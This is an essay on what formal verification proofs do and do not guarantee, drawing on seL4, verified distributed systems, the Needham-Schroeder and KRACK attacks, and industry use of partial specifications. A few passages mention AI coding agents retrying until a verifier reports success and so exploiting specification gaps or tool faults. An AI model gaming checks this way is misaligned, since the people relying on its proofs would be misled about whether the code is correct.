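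*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* by Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to predict verification costs by analysing 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other big Isabelle projects. The length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement it proved. They had already found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, so a statement twice as long should take about four times as much work to prove.

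This result covers only individual statements in a specification. Gernot Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, extends it to whole systems in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude. He argues intuitively that proving a program preserves an invariant means considering each piece of code that could affect each piece of the state, and the number of such pairs grows with the square of the system's size. On that assumption, the tenth unit of specification takes 19 times as much effort as the first, because 10² − 9² = 19.

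Heiser also gives figures for several verified systems, including these four, in thousands of lines.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |

seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, so the square rule predicts a proof about 8 times as long, and the real one is about 7 times as long. CertiKOS doesn't fit at all, since it has the shortest specification and the second-longest proof. Ironclad's proof is short partly because automatic solvers did much of the work. Heiser warns against reading too much into so few systems. His firmer point is that papers shouldn't compare the length of proofs with the length of code, because the same sorting routine needs a short proof for a weak specification and a long one for a full specification.

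If the square rule is roughly right, splitting a system into four independent parts, each with a quarter of the specification, would reduce the total proof to 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 of its size. In practice, somebody also has to specify how the parts fit together and prove that they do. Heiser doubts that splitting would work on seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else. These data don't show whether proofs written by AI grow in the same way, since people wrote the ones that Matichuk and colleagues measured.

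### Faults in the code and in the specifications

Student projects and a port to Intel processors had uncovered 16 faults in seL4's C code before work on the code's proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the executable specification, or code that a programmer had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when there is no interrupt, but one piece of code checked for zero instead. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, since the team's 2009 slides list only two months of debugging and testing.

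The specifications had more faults than the code. To prove that the executable specification refines the abstract one, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes corrected bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. The slides give slightly different figures, about 150 faults in the specification and 150 in the design. Typical faults were missing checks on input from user programs to the kernel and overly strong assumptions about the system's state.

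The team could find these faults because, like RATP on line 14, it had two separate descriptions to compare. The kernel developers wrote one in Haskell, and the verification team wrote the other by hand, partly independently. In spec-driven development, an AI agent usually derives the program from the specification. If it does so faithfully, it copies the specification's mistakes into the code, and those mistakes would not prevent a proof that the code matches the specification.

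Klein and colleagues acknowledge this limit but think the specification's brevity offers some protection, because it is a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation. They also recommend proving further properties of the specification, and they later proved that seL4 can keep programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission. While working on this proof, they found many ways for information to leak between programs, including some that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. They fixed one by changing the scheduler and dealt with others by requiring users to configure the kernel in particular ways.

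The proof about reading data also exposed a problem with leaving choices open in a specification. If a specification lets the scheduler pick any thread, a kernel could satisfy it by picking one thread when a secret is "yes" and another when it is "no", and other programs could learn the secret by watching which thread runs. Refinement therefore doesn't automatically preserve secrecy. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such choices from the abstract specification and repairing the old proofs, nearly as much as the 20.4 it spent on the secrecy proofs.

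### What the seL4 theorem leaves out

The opening slide of the 2009 talk read "0 bugs", with an asterisk and the words "conditions apply". The proof assumed that the compiler, the linker (which joins compiled pieces into one program), the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and that the kernel managed its caches properly. It also did not cover 1,200 lines of C that start the system.

The formal model assumes that a device can't interrupt the processor while the kernel has switched that interrupt off, but on one development board such interrupts happened frequently. Klein and colleagues point out that, according to the model, the code for handling them could never run and ought to be removed. A programmer or AI agent who trusted the model would have deleted code that the real machine needed. The model can be changed to include the fault, but only after somebody notices the interrupts.

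The practical evidence for seL4 is nevertheless good. In a US military research programme, a team of professional attackers tried to break into an autonomous helicopter that ran seL4. The engineers gave the attackers complete control of an onboard Linux system, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, but the attackers still couldn't get out of it to affect the rest of the helicopter. The same team had broken into earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. As Klein and colleagues say, this doesn't prove security, but it suggests that the proof's assumptions were realistic in at least one difficult setting.

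### CompCert and the compiler assumption

To stop relying on an ordinary compiler, the seL4 team tried CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves like the source program. When they compiled their verified kernel with it, the resulting kernel crashed.

Neither proof was wrong, but the linker instructions relied on behavior of GCC, the team's usual compiler, that the C standard doesn't guarantee and CompCert didn't share. The team fixed this easily. A less visible problem was that kernels have to break some rules of the C standard, for example by treating a plain number as a memory address. The seL4 proof gave such code a meaning, but as Klein and colleagues understood it, CompCert's theorem covered only programs that follow the standard. Its guarantee therefore didn't strictly apply, even though CompCert translated the code as expected.

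The team then switched to comparing the finished machine code with the C code it had already verified. This took about two person-years. The comparison succeeded for all the functions in the original proof when GCC optimised lightly, and for 79% of functions when it optimised more heavily. It found no real compiler bugs, although the team had met some in the past and worked around them.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert much harder in 2011 with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs to check whether different compilers produce programs with the same behaviour. They found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, according to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The CompCert bugs were in its unverified parts, according to the MIT course notes *Study of correctness of verified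 systems*. The proof therefore held for the part of the compiler it covered, but users depend on the whole compiler.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. These are hard to program because messages can get lost or arrive twice, and any machine can crash. Three groups had written such systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, from Microsoft, and Verdi, from the University of Washington, keep copies of a service on several servers and make them behave like one reliable server. Chapar, from MIT, stores named values across several servers. In the *IronFleet* paper, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues said they wanted to raise the standard for distributed systems from "tested" to "correct".

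Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code, specifications and documentation of all three systems, looking for assumptions that might be false. They wrote tests and built a tool that simulated awkward but legal behaviour by the network and the disk. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. The developers confirmed every report, though the IronFleet team disputed whether one item was a bug.

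| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer joining verified code to the outside | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specifications, including tests of client programs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which servers reach agreement, although protocols are the hardest part to get right and the researchers searched specifically for bugs there. The 16 bugs they did find were in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines, which supports the prediction that proofs concentrate the remaining errors in a small area. However, 11 of them were in the joining layer rather than in the specification of what the system should do. In those cases, the real network, disk or memory didn't behave as the verified code assumed.

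#### The packet that arrived twice

Chapar promises causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. If Bob answers Alice's question, no reader should find the answer while the question is still missing. Fonseca and colleagues broke this promise with three clients on three servers:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name *key*.
2. Client A replaces it with "Request".
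3. Client B reads *key* and gets "Request".
4. Client B stores "Reply" under the name *key-effect*.
5. The network delivers a second copy of the packet from step 1 to client C's server.
6. Client C reads *key-effect* and gets "Reply".
7. Client C reads *key* and gets "NA".

Client C sees the reply but not the request that caused it. Before a Chapar server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied every update the new one depends on. The duplicate from step 1 passes this check because the server applied its dependencies long ago. The server therefore applies the duplicate and overwrites "Request" with "NA".

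The algorithm comes from earlier research that assumed a reliable network, and the proof made the same assumption. But Chapar's servers sent updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. In the notation of requirements engineering, the domain assumptions D included the false claim that each message arrives exactly once. A lost packet was as harmful as a duplicated one, because the receiving server never got the update and could also refuse later updates that depended on it.

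Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed as long as the network has the properties stated in their model, and they suggested fixes such as using something other than UDP. The guarantee does hold under that condition, just as the A320's braking logic would have worked at Warsaw if the aircraft had put its weight on both legs. Because the assumption was written down, a reviewer who knew what UDP does could have caught the mismatch by comparing two short pieces of text.

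#### Disks, commands and memory

Verdi's eight bugs were similar. To save space, the system wrote snapshots of its data to disk and then discarded older records. It deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely written, so a crash in between lost data. Another piece of code treated any failure to open the snapshot as proof that none existed. If the operating system refused to open the file because too many others were open, the server silently continued without its saved data.

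Verdi also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but didn't check whether a client had put these characters inside a value. A client could hide one command inside another, which made later requests get the wrong answers. Web developers have known about this kind of mistake for decades, and an ordinary security review would probably have found it.

One crash even happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list everything it had missed, using a function that calls itself once for each item. The calls used up the memory reserved for them, and the program crashed. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof didn't consider how much memory it used.

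The researchers found no bugs of this kind in IronFleet. It had the least unverified code of the three, and its developers had proved, for instance, that every message fits into a network packet. Other bugs in Verdi and Chapar occurred because messages did not fit. So boundary errors aren't inevitable, because a team can prove more about the boundary, although it must still assume something about whatever lies beyond it.

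#### The guarantee missing from IronFleet's specification

The bug in IronFleet's specification is especially relevant to AI agents. When a client sends a request and gets no answer, it can't tell whether the request or the answer got lost, so it sends the request again. The server should recognise the repeat and not carry it out. Otherwise a request to add 1 to a counter may add 2. Programmers call this guarantee exactly-once semantics, and servers usually provide it by numbering each client's requests.

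IronFleet's code recognised repeated requests correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer recognised repeats, and the altered program still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved by machine that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

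The developers answered that they had known about this. Their specification guaranteed linearizability, roughly that the servers behave like one machine handling one request at a time, which they understood not to include exactly-once semantics. An application could filter out repeats itself. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug anyway, because applications generally expect the guarantee, and they admitted they hadn't noticed its absence at first. The developers resolved the issue by adding a comment to the source code. MIT's notes mention a similar problem in FSCQ, a verified file system whose specification of one disk operation didn't match what some users expected.

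The gap in IronFleet's specification caused no harm because its programmers knew what such servers normally do and included the missing feature anyway. An AI agent working from the specification alone could have left the feature out for simplicity or speed, and the proof would still have succeeded.

Chapar's specification bug was a check that could never fail. A test program was supposed to confirm that anyone who sees the announcement of a new photo can also see the photo. After checking that the announcement had arrived, the program mistakenly tested whether the announcement was empty instead of whether the photo was empty.

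#### A verifier that approved everything

The three bugs in verification tools were all in the software around IronFleet's prover. The first was in a build tool that stopped reading the verifier's report once it found a line showing no errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the tool accepted every program, including programs that asserted that false is true. The second bug caused such crashes, because the IronFleet package contained libraries that didn't match the prover. The third made the verifier report no errors when a user interrupted it halfway through.

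None of these faults was in the part of the prover that does the reasoning. They matter more when AI writes the code, because an agent that keeps trying until the tool reports success may happen on a way to trigger a false report. A human whose bad proof passed might at least be suspicious.

### Testing the assumptions

Fonseca and colleagues used what they had learned to build a set of tests called PK, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. PK runs the joining layer without the verified code and checks the assumptions that the verified code relies on, for example that messages arrive unaltered. Meanwhile, another tool duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and returns error messages at random. PK also runs the verifier on programs that should fail verification. The three bugs it misses involve the exhausted memory, the interrupted verifier and the vacuous photo test.

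PK's makers built it after they had found the bugs, so its 13 out of 16 doesn't measure how well it would do on a new system. But it does show that most of these bugs could be caught without advanced mathematics. Network programmers have long tested with duplicated packets. The proofs may even make such testing easier, since testers can concentrate on the few hundred lines at the boundary.

PK tests a specification by damaging the program and checking whether it still passes verification. If it does, the damaged feature was probably missing from the specification. Rediscovering the gap in IronFleet took an average of 18 attempts on one function, 377 on another and 8,015 on a third, and somebody had to point the tool at the right functions. PK also can't detect a feature missing from both the specification and the program, because there is nothing to damage.

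This last limit is related to Fonseca and colleagues' argument about why verification works. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or the tools hides it. Mistakes seldom match when different people make them for different reasons. They could match much more often if the same AI model writes both the specification and the program from one misunderstood request.

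### How far the results carry over

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were research prototypes built to show that the proofs were possible, so their developers had little reason to polish the unverified parts. A company that sold such a system would probably have found many of the bugs through use. Three systems and 16 bugs are also a small sample, and the researchers may have missed bugs in parts they examined less closely, such as the operating system.

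To see what goes wrong in mature software, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They counted 555 bugs, including at least one protocol bug in each system. They caution against comparing totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users than the verified prototypes. Still, experienced teams kept making protocol errors, while nobody found any in the verified systems.

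However, only 12 of the 555 bugs (about 2%) were in protocols, while 230 were in the code that stores data on each machine and 160 were in management tools. A perfect proof of the protocol would have prevented some of the most confusing failures, but most of the reported bugs would have remained unless somebody also specified tasks such as adding a disk or restoring a backup.

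## Security proofs and the attacks they did not cover

Chapar violated its guarantee when the network happened to deliver one packet twice. Computers exchange messages under security protocols to identify each other and agree on secret keys, and these protocols have to work even when an attacker deliberately duplicates, alters and holds back packets. The attacker looks for behaviour that the specification permits but its writers never considered. The history of these protocols therefore shows how much a specification can leave out without ordinary users noticing a problem.

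### A dishonest user in the Needham-Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network, Alice and Bob, confirm that they are talking to each other. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only its owner can read. Each also makes up a nonce, a random number for one-time use that nobody can guess. Apart from the steps that fetch the keys, there are three messages:

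1. Alice sends Bob her nonce Na and her name, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back Na and a nonce of his own, Nb, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Nb, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Na, so Alice concludes from the second message that Bob is there. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice from the third message. Burrows, Abadi and Needham turned this argument into a formal proof in 1989.

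Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how another user of the network, whom we can call Charlie, could pose as Alice:

1. Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Charlie by sending him Na and her name, encrypted for Charlie.
2. Charlie decrypts the message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on, so Bob thinks Alice is contacting him.
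3. Bob answers with Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read this, but he passes it to Alice.
4. Alice finds Na in the message, takes it for Charlie's answer, and sends Nb back, encrypted for Charlie.
5. Charlie reads Nb, encrypts it for Bob and sends it.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank that accepts the two nonces as proof of identity in later messages, Charlie can order a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to his own. Lowe fixed this by having Bob include his name in his answer. Alice, who expects Charlie's name, would then reject the message.

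Meadows explains in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that the 1989 proof missed the attack because its logic assumed that participants don't divulge secrets. In the attack, Charlie, who is a participant, divulges Alice's nonce to Bob. Lowe called the proof incorrect. Needham disagreed, and Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, remembers him as "jolly annoyed". The 1978 paper offered its service to people who "choose to communicate securely", and assumed an intruder who controls the network but isn't one of its users. Lowe's attack is impossible under those assumptions, so Paulson considers the protocol correct by its own criteria.

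Needham had a point about the theorem, but a bank can't assume that all its customers are honest. That domain assumption may have been reasonable for the networks of 1978, but became less so as strangers began to do business over the internet. Researchers now usually assume that the attacker has a legitimate account.

*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes how Lowe then looked for the attack by machine. He modelled one Alice, one Bob and an intruder who could do anything except guess nonces or break encryption, and used the model checker FDR to check two properties. The first required that Alice accept a conversation with Bob only if Bob had taken part, and it held. The second required the same with the roles reversed, and FDR produced the attack as a counterexample. The repaired protocol passed both checks. Because the checks covered only this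 small network, Lowe also proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would imply one on the small network.

Meadows's own tool found another attack, in which Alice mistakes a number for a name. Charlie poses as Alice and sends Bob a nonce. He intercepts Bob's answer, which contains that nonce and Nb, and sends it to Alice as though it were the first message of a new conversation. Alice expects a nonce and a name, so she reads Nb as a name and asks the key server, without encryption, for the public key of a user called Nb. Charlie reads her request and learns the secret. He doesn't need an account, so the kind of intruder Needham had in mind could carry out this attack.

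The attack does require names and nonces to look alike. Lowe assumed they don't, and the 1989 proof rests on the same assumption. Paulson is impatient with many attacks of this type, since real message fields have fixed lengths and two nonces can't fit into the space for one. Meadows agrees that proper formatting usually prevents the confusion, but thinks such attacks at least show where the formatting matters. That seems a good reason to look for them, because a programmer who has only the three-line protocol can't tell that its security depends on the format.

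### What the Wi-Fi proof covered

WPA2, a protocol that encrypts traffic on Wi-Fi networks around the world, is part of a standard more than 3,000 pages long. In its four-way handshake, a router and a client, such as a laptop, turn a shared secret like the Wi-Fi password into a fresh session key:

1. The router sends the client a nonce.
2. The client makes its own nonce, computes the session key from the shared secret and both nonces, and sends its nonce to the router.
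3. The router computes the same session key and sends the client a second key, which all clients share for group messages.
4. The client installs both keys, which means that it can now encrypt with them, and sends a confirmation. The router then installs the session key too.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the handshake correct, along with the steps before and after it. The proof assumed an attacker who could intercept, read, reorder, delete and invent messages, but couldn't break the encryption. According to *Proving IEEE 802.11i Secure* (Sundararajan, 2008), it established the properties listed in the standard, which are roughly that only authorised devices can join the network, that devices don't join a rogue network, and that the keys are fresh and secret. The 2005 paper also reported that the proof held for a variety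 of ways to recover from failures.

### How a client came to reuse its counter

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could read WPA2 traffic without guessing the password. They called the method a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

Wi-Fi encrypts a packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the session key and a counter. Let k(n) be the stream for counter value n, and let ⊕ compare two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. The encrypted form of a packet m is

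c = m ⊕ k(n)

The counter goes up by one with every packet, so each packet gets its own stream. If two packets shared a counter value, anyone who recorded both could compute

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k(n)) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k(n)) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The key cancels out, so an attacker who can guess the first packet can work out the second. Guessing the first is often easy because much network traffic is predictable.

The attacker sits between the client and the router and holds back the client's confirmation. The router then resends its third message as if it had been lost. When the client receives it, the client reinstalls the same session key and resets the counter to 0, as the standard allows, so its next packets reuse counter values.

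After this, the attacker could decrypt and replay packets under any of WPA2's encryption methods, and under one of them could also forge packets in both directions. Vanhoef and Piessens found every Wi-Fi device vulnerable to some variant of the attack.

Confirmations also get lost when reception is poor, so clients must have reinstalled keys many times before 2017 with no attacker present. But reusing a counter value doesn't produce an error message, and the user would probably have noticed at most a brief interruption.

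### Why the theorem stayed true

During the basic attack, the session key remains secret and both sides agree on it, so the 2005 theorem, which guarantees those two properties, still holds. The theorem does not guarantee that a client never encrypts two different packets with the same key and counter value. Keeping the key secret protects the traffic only under the domain assumption that nobody can read encrypted packets without the key, and for this kind of encryption that assumption is false once counter values repeat.

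*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the original attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption that protects the packets. It included only one of the protocol's counters, a sequence number for group keys, with the assumption that this number always increases, which isn't true of all devices that follow the standard. It also represented each protocol as a single pass from the first message to the last, whereas the standard lets a client that has finished the handshake accept the third message again.

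That last omission is surprising in a proof that covered failure recovery. But Sundararajan's slides deal with stages of the connection that fail or time out. In the KRACK attack, the client's handshake hasn't failed, and only the router acts as if something went wrong.

*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post by the formal methods company Galois, draws two lessons: a protocol's specification may be too imprecise to guarantee security, and real programs may not match the specification used in a proof. Both apply here, but the programmers weren't to blame for the basic attack, since a client could implement the standard faithfully and still be vulnerable.

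Paulson had a similar experience with a protocol that could authenticate a group of any size. Its designers had avoided encryption because of American export controls and instead used the ⊕ operation with random-looking numbers. Paulson had no way to reason about ⊕, so he verified a version with proper encryption. The ⊕ version turned out to be "absolutely broken", because any participant who cheated could obtain every session key from that run.

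### Putting the counter into the model

In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures supported only by informal arguments, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) got around the official countermeasure in *Release the Kraken*. One method used the messages that let a client sleep to save power. A sleeping client misses changes of the group key, so the router sends it the current key when it wakes up, which gave the attacker another way to get a key reinstalled. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that preventing reinstallation was "harder than expected" and called for formal modelling of the standard.

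Cremers and colleagues built such a model in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols and for proofs that there are none. They included the four-way handshake, the group keys, sleep mode and the counters, and let messages repeat wherever the standard allows it. They also gave the attacker a new rule:

from two different messages encrypted with the same key and the same counter value, the attacker learns the key

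This rule gives the attacker more power than a real one would have, since reusing a counter doesn't normally reveal the whole key, but a proof against a stronger attacker also covers weaker ones. The rule applies to every key in the model, so the attacker can use a repeated counter under one key to obtain another.

Much of the specification could stay the same between the 2005 and 2020 models. The property "the attacker never learns the session key" holds for the handshake in the 2005 model but fails in the 2020 model without countermeasures, because the 2020 model gives the attacker a new capability against encryption. A reviewer who read only the list of properties would not have seen the difference.

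Tamarin proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides, provided two countermeasures are in place. A client must not reset the counter of a key it is already using, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. The analysis took about 70 lemmas, and the hardest part of proving that the session key stays secret was showing that counter values never repeat. Cremers and colleagues found no further attacks on the design, but they didn't settle whether a client could still reinstall an old group key, which might let an attacker replay group messages.

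The proof also does not cover mistakes in particular devices. In the Kr00k vulnerability, for example, some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending data after the client had disconnected.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Anyone can usually read it and call its public functions in any order, and an attacker who finds an order that its developers didn't expect may be able to steal the money.

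MakerDAO is a lending system that issues Dai, a currency meant to be worth one dollar, against other cryptocurrencies. For each type of collateral, it stores the number of debt units and a rate that converts those units into Dai. Its central accounting invariant is

total debt = unbacked debt + the sum of (units × rate) over all types of collateral

MakerDAO's developers long thought they had proved this, but a sequence of calls found in 2022 breaks it. Here is a small version with one type of collateral and no unbacked debt.

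| Step | Units × rate | Recorded total debt |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator sets up the collateral type with rate 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 |
| A user borrows 10 Dai | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| An administrator lowers the rate by 1 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| An administrator sets up the same type again | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 |

The set-up function checks that the rate is 0 to confirm that the collateral type is new. This works in normal operation because no sensible administrator would lower the rate to 0 while people still owed money. Only administrators can perform the last two steps, so outsiders couldn't use the flaw to steal. The flaw survived because people who knew how the system worked had no reason to try that sequence.

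In November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from the exchange Balancer by exploiting a rounding error in version 2 of its software. The program rounded some amounts down when it calculated the price of a trade. This makes almost no difference to large amounts, but rounding 8.9 units down to 8 loses about 10%. The attackers first traded until a pool's balance was only a few of the smallest possible units, then chained together many trades, each too small to be useful to ordinary customers, so that the errors added up.

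Auditors had reviewed Balancer's code, but an audit need not involve a formal specification. The theft would be a failure of formal proof only if someone had specified that rounding must never favour the trader and had proved that this code met that requirement. The theft is better evidence of how far an attacker will go to reach a state that customers never produce.

### Honest programmers and faithful ones

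Well-meaning programmers don't look for the worst behaviour a specification allows, and they often do better than it requires. IronFleet's developers recognised repeated requests although their specification didn't require it. At the time of the KRACK attacks, Windows and Apple's iOS did not accept repeats of the third handshake message. This violated the Wi-Fi standard but protected them from the basic attack on the handshake.

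A remark in the standard suggested that clients clear the session key from memory after installing it, which seems a sensible precaution. Android 6.0 did so, but when the third message arrived again, it installed the cleared memory as the new key. That key was all zeros, so the attacker already knew it.

An AI agent that followed the specification exactly would have accepted the repeated message, as the standard required, and would have lacked the protection that Windows and iOS had by accident. An agent can do worse than that without being malicious. If it tries many programs until one passes every check, it may find one that exploits a gap in the specification, as some coding agents have done. It probably wouldn't find anything as elaborate as Lowe's attack by chance, but it could easily find the equivalent of the empty list.

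Defenders of formal methods can reply that each of these failures produced a property that later specifications could include. Lowe's repair added one name, and protocol tools such as Tamarin now build in an attacker who controls the network. Cremers and colleagues' rule about counters covers many attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and a machine can check it again whenever the standard changes. Work on WPA3, the successor to WPA2, also seems to reflect the lesson from the simplified handshake. *What a Mesh*, a 2026 analysis of WPA3's login protocol, models the steps inside each device as well as the messages between them.

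This reply is convincing for protocols that many people use and researchers keep attacking. But Lowe broke Needham and Schroeder's protocol 17 years after it was published, and KRACK appeared 12 years after the Wi-Fi proof. A company that has an AI write a program for its own use can copy the properties that earlier attacks showed to be necessary, such as never repeating a counter value. But it will have to discover the assumptions specific to its own business for itself, and an attacker may be the only one looking for them.

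## Partial specifications at Microsoft, Amazon and MongoDB

Few companies would pay for a proof like seL4's when their software changes every week. Since about 2000, several have instead specified a few properties of a program, or the design of its most difficult component, and accepted weaker evidence than a full proof. Their experience shows how much a partial specification can catch, and how hard it is to keep a formal model consistent with the code.

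### A locking rule for Windows drivers

A driver is a program that lets an operating system work with a device such as a printer or a network card. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova et al., 2006) reports that driver bugs caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP. Hardware makers write many of these drivers, and Microsoft could hardly write a full specification for each one. But all drivers call the same Windows functions and must follow rules about when to call them. Microsoft wrote these rules down formally and built Static Driver Verifier, a tool that checks whether a driver's code can break them.

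Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, explain the method with a rule about locks. A lock prevents two parts of a system from changing the same data at once, and a driver must acquire and release it in turn. The formal rule needs only one variable, which starts as "unlocked":

- When the driver acquires the lock, report an error if the variable is "locked". Otherwise set it to "locked".
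- When the driver releases the lock, report an error if the variable is "unlocked". Otherwise set it to "unlocked".

Suppose a driver does the following, and x doesn't change along the way:

1. If x > 0, acquire the lock.
2. Copy some data.
3. If x > 0, release the lock.

The tool can't try every value of x, so it builds a simplified driver that has the same steps but tracks only whether the lock is held. Without x, each "if" could be true or false. The tool therefore finds a path that skips step 1 and carries out step 3, which releases a lock the driver never acquired.

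Next, it checks whether the real driver could take this path. It couldn't, because x > 0 would have to be false in step 1 and true in step 3. The tool adds "x > 0" to the facts it tracks and searches again. Now only two paths remain, one that acquires and releases the lock and one that does neither, and both obey the rule. Since the simplified driver can do everything the real one can, this proves the real driver never breaks the rule.

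The tool can keep adding facts forever without reaching an answer. In practice, it failed to give a result in 3.5% of checks on an older type of driver and 0.04% on a newer type. Microsoft ran the tool on its own Windows 7 drivers after all its other checking tools, and the tool still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. For the older type of driver, 90% of the errors it reported were real, compared with 98% for the newer type. Ball, Levin and Rajamani had no reliable data on drivers from other companies.

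The rules had mistakes too. The team drafted them with advice from experts on the Windows functions, tried them on drivers with deliberately planted bugs, and then ran them on real drivers. When the tool reported an error, the team discussed it with the driver's owners and sometimes had to correct the rule. A senior manager said at the time, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." Writing them required less expertise after the team wrote guidelines in 2007. Experts in formal verification wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in the version released with Windows 7, and summer interns wrote rules that found real bugs.

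A specification for a single program doesn't get this kind of validation. If a rule is too strict, it will cause false alarms in dozens of drivers, and their owners will complain. A rule that is too weak is harder to notice because it causes no alarms, which is why the planted bugs were useful.

The rules cover very little of what a driver is supposed to do. A driver that never uses the lock obeys the locking rule, even if two parts of the system corrupt each other's data as a result. A printer driver can obey every rule and still print blank pages. Microsoft could accept this because the programmers were already trying to make the devices work.

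### An invariant for replicated logs

Engineers at Amazon, MongoDB and Microsoft's cloud division have mostly applied partial specifications to distributed systems. Many of these systems keep a log, a numbered list of commands, on several servers. The servers stay in agreement if they all carry out the same commands in the same order. Raft, a widely used algorithm for this, divides time into numbered terms and has the servers elect one leader per term. The leader decides the order of new entries and can commit an entry once a majority of servers has stored it. A committed entry must not change.

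Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of CCF's Distributed Consensus and Consistency Protocols*, state the main safety requirement as an invariant. Let C(i) be the list of entries that server i has committed. Then for any two servers i and j:

C(i) is a prefix of C(j), or C(j) is a prefix of C(i)

A prefix is the beginning of a list, or all of it. If one server has committed [a, b] and another [a, b, c], the invariant holds, because the first server is only behind. If they have committed [a, b] and [a, c], the invariant fails, because their second commands differ.

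This one line can expose many kinds of faults without anyone having to think of them in advance. A miscounted vote, a server that still acts as leader after losing that position, or a badly timed crash can each lead to two different second entries.

But the invariant also holds in some situations that nobody wants:

- No server ever commits anything. The empty list is a prefix of every list.
- A server forgets an entry, so that its list shrinks from [a, b] to [a]. Howard and colleagues therefore check a separate property, that each server's committed list only ever grows.
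- A client sends command a once, and all the servers commit [a, a]. This is the gap that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet's specification.
- Command a pays the wrong person. Every server then records the same wrong payment.

The invariant is a safety property, which forbids something from ever happening, so servers that never commit anything can satisfy it. To rule them out, engineers need a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually.

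### TLA+ at Amazon

Since 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services have described system designs in TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport and based on set theory and logic. An engineer writes down the steps a system can take, including crashes and lost messages, and the properties it should have. A model checker then tests those properties against every possible order of steps in a small version of the system.

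*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) lists results for several systems, including S3 and EBS, which store customers' data, and DynamoDB, a database.

| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3, network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first fix |
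| DynamoDB, replication | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS, volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | No bugs found, one liveness bug missed |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 | 1 bug |

Tim Rath, the designer of DynamoDB, tested it extensively on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also wrote informal proofs, which uncovered several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could make the database lose data after a sequence of at least 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it.

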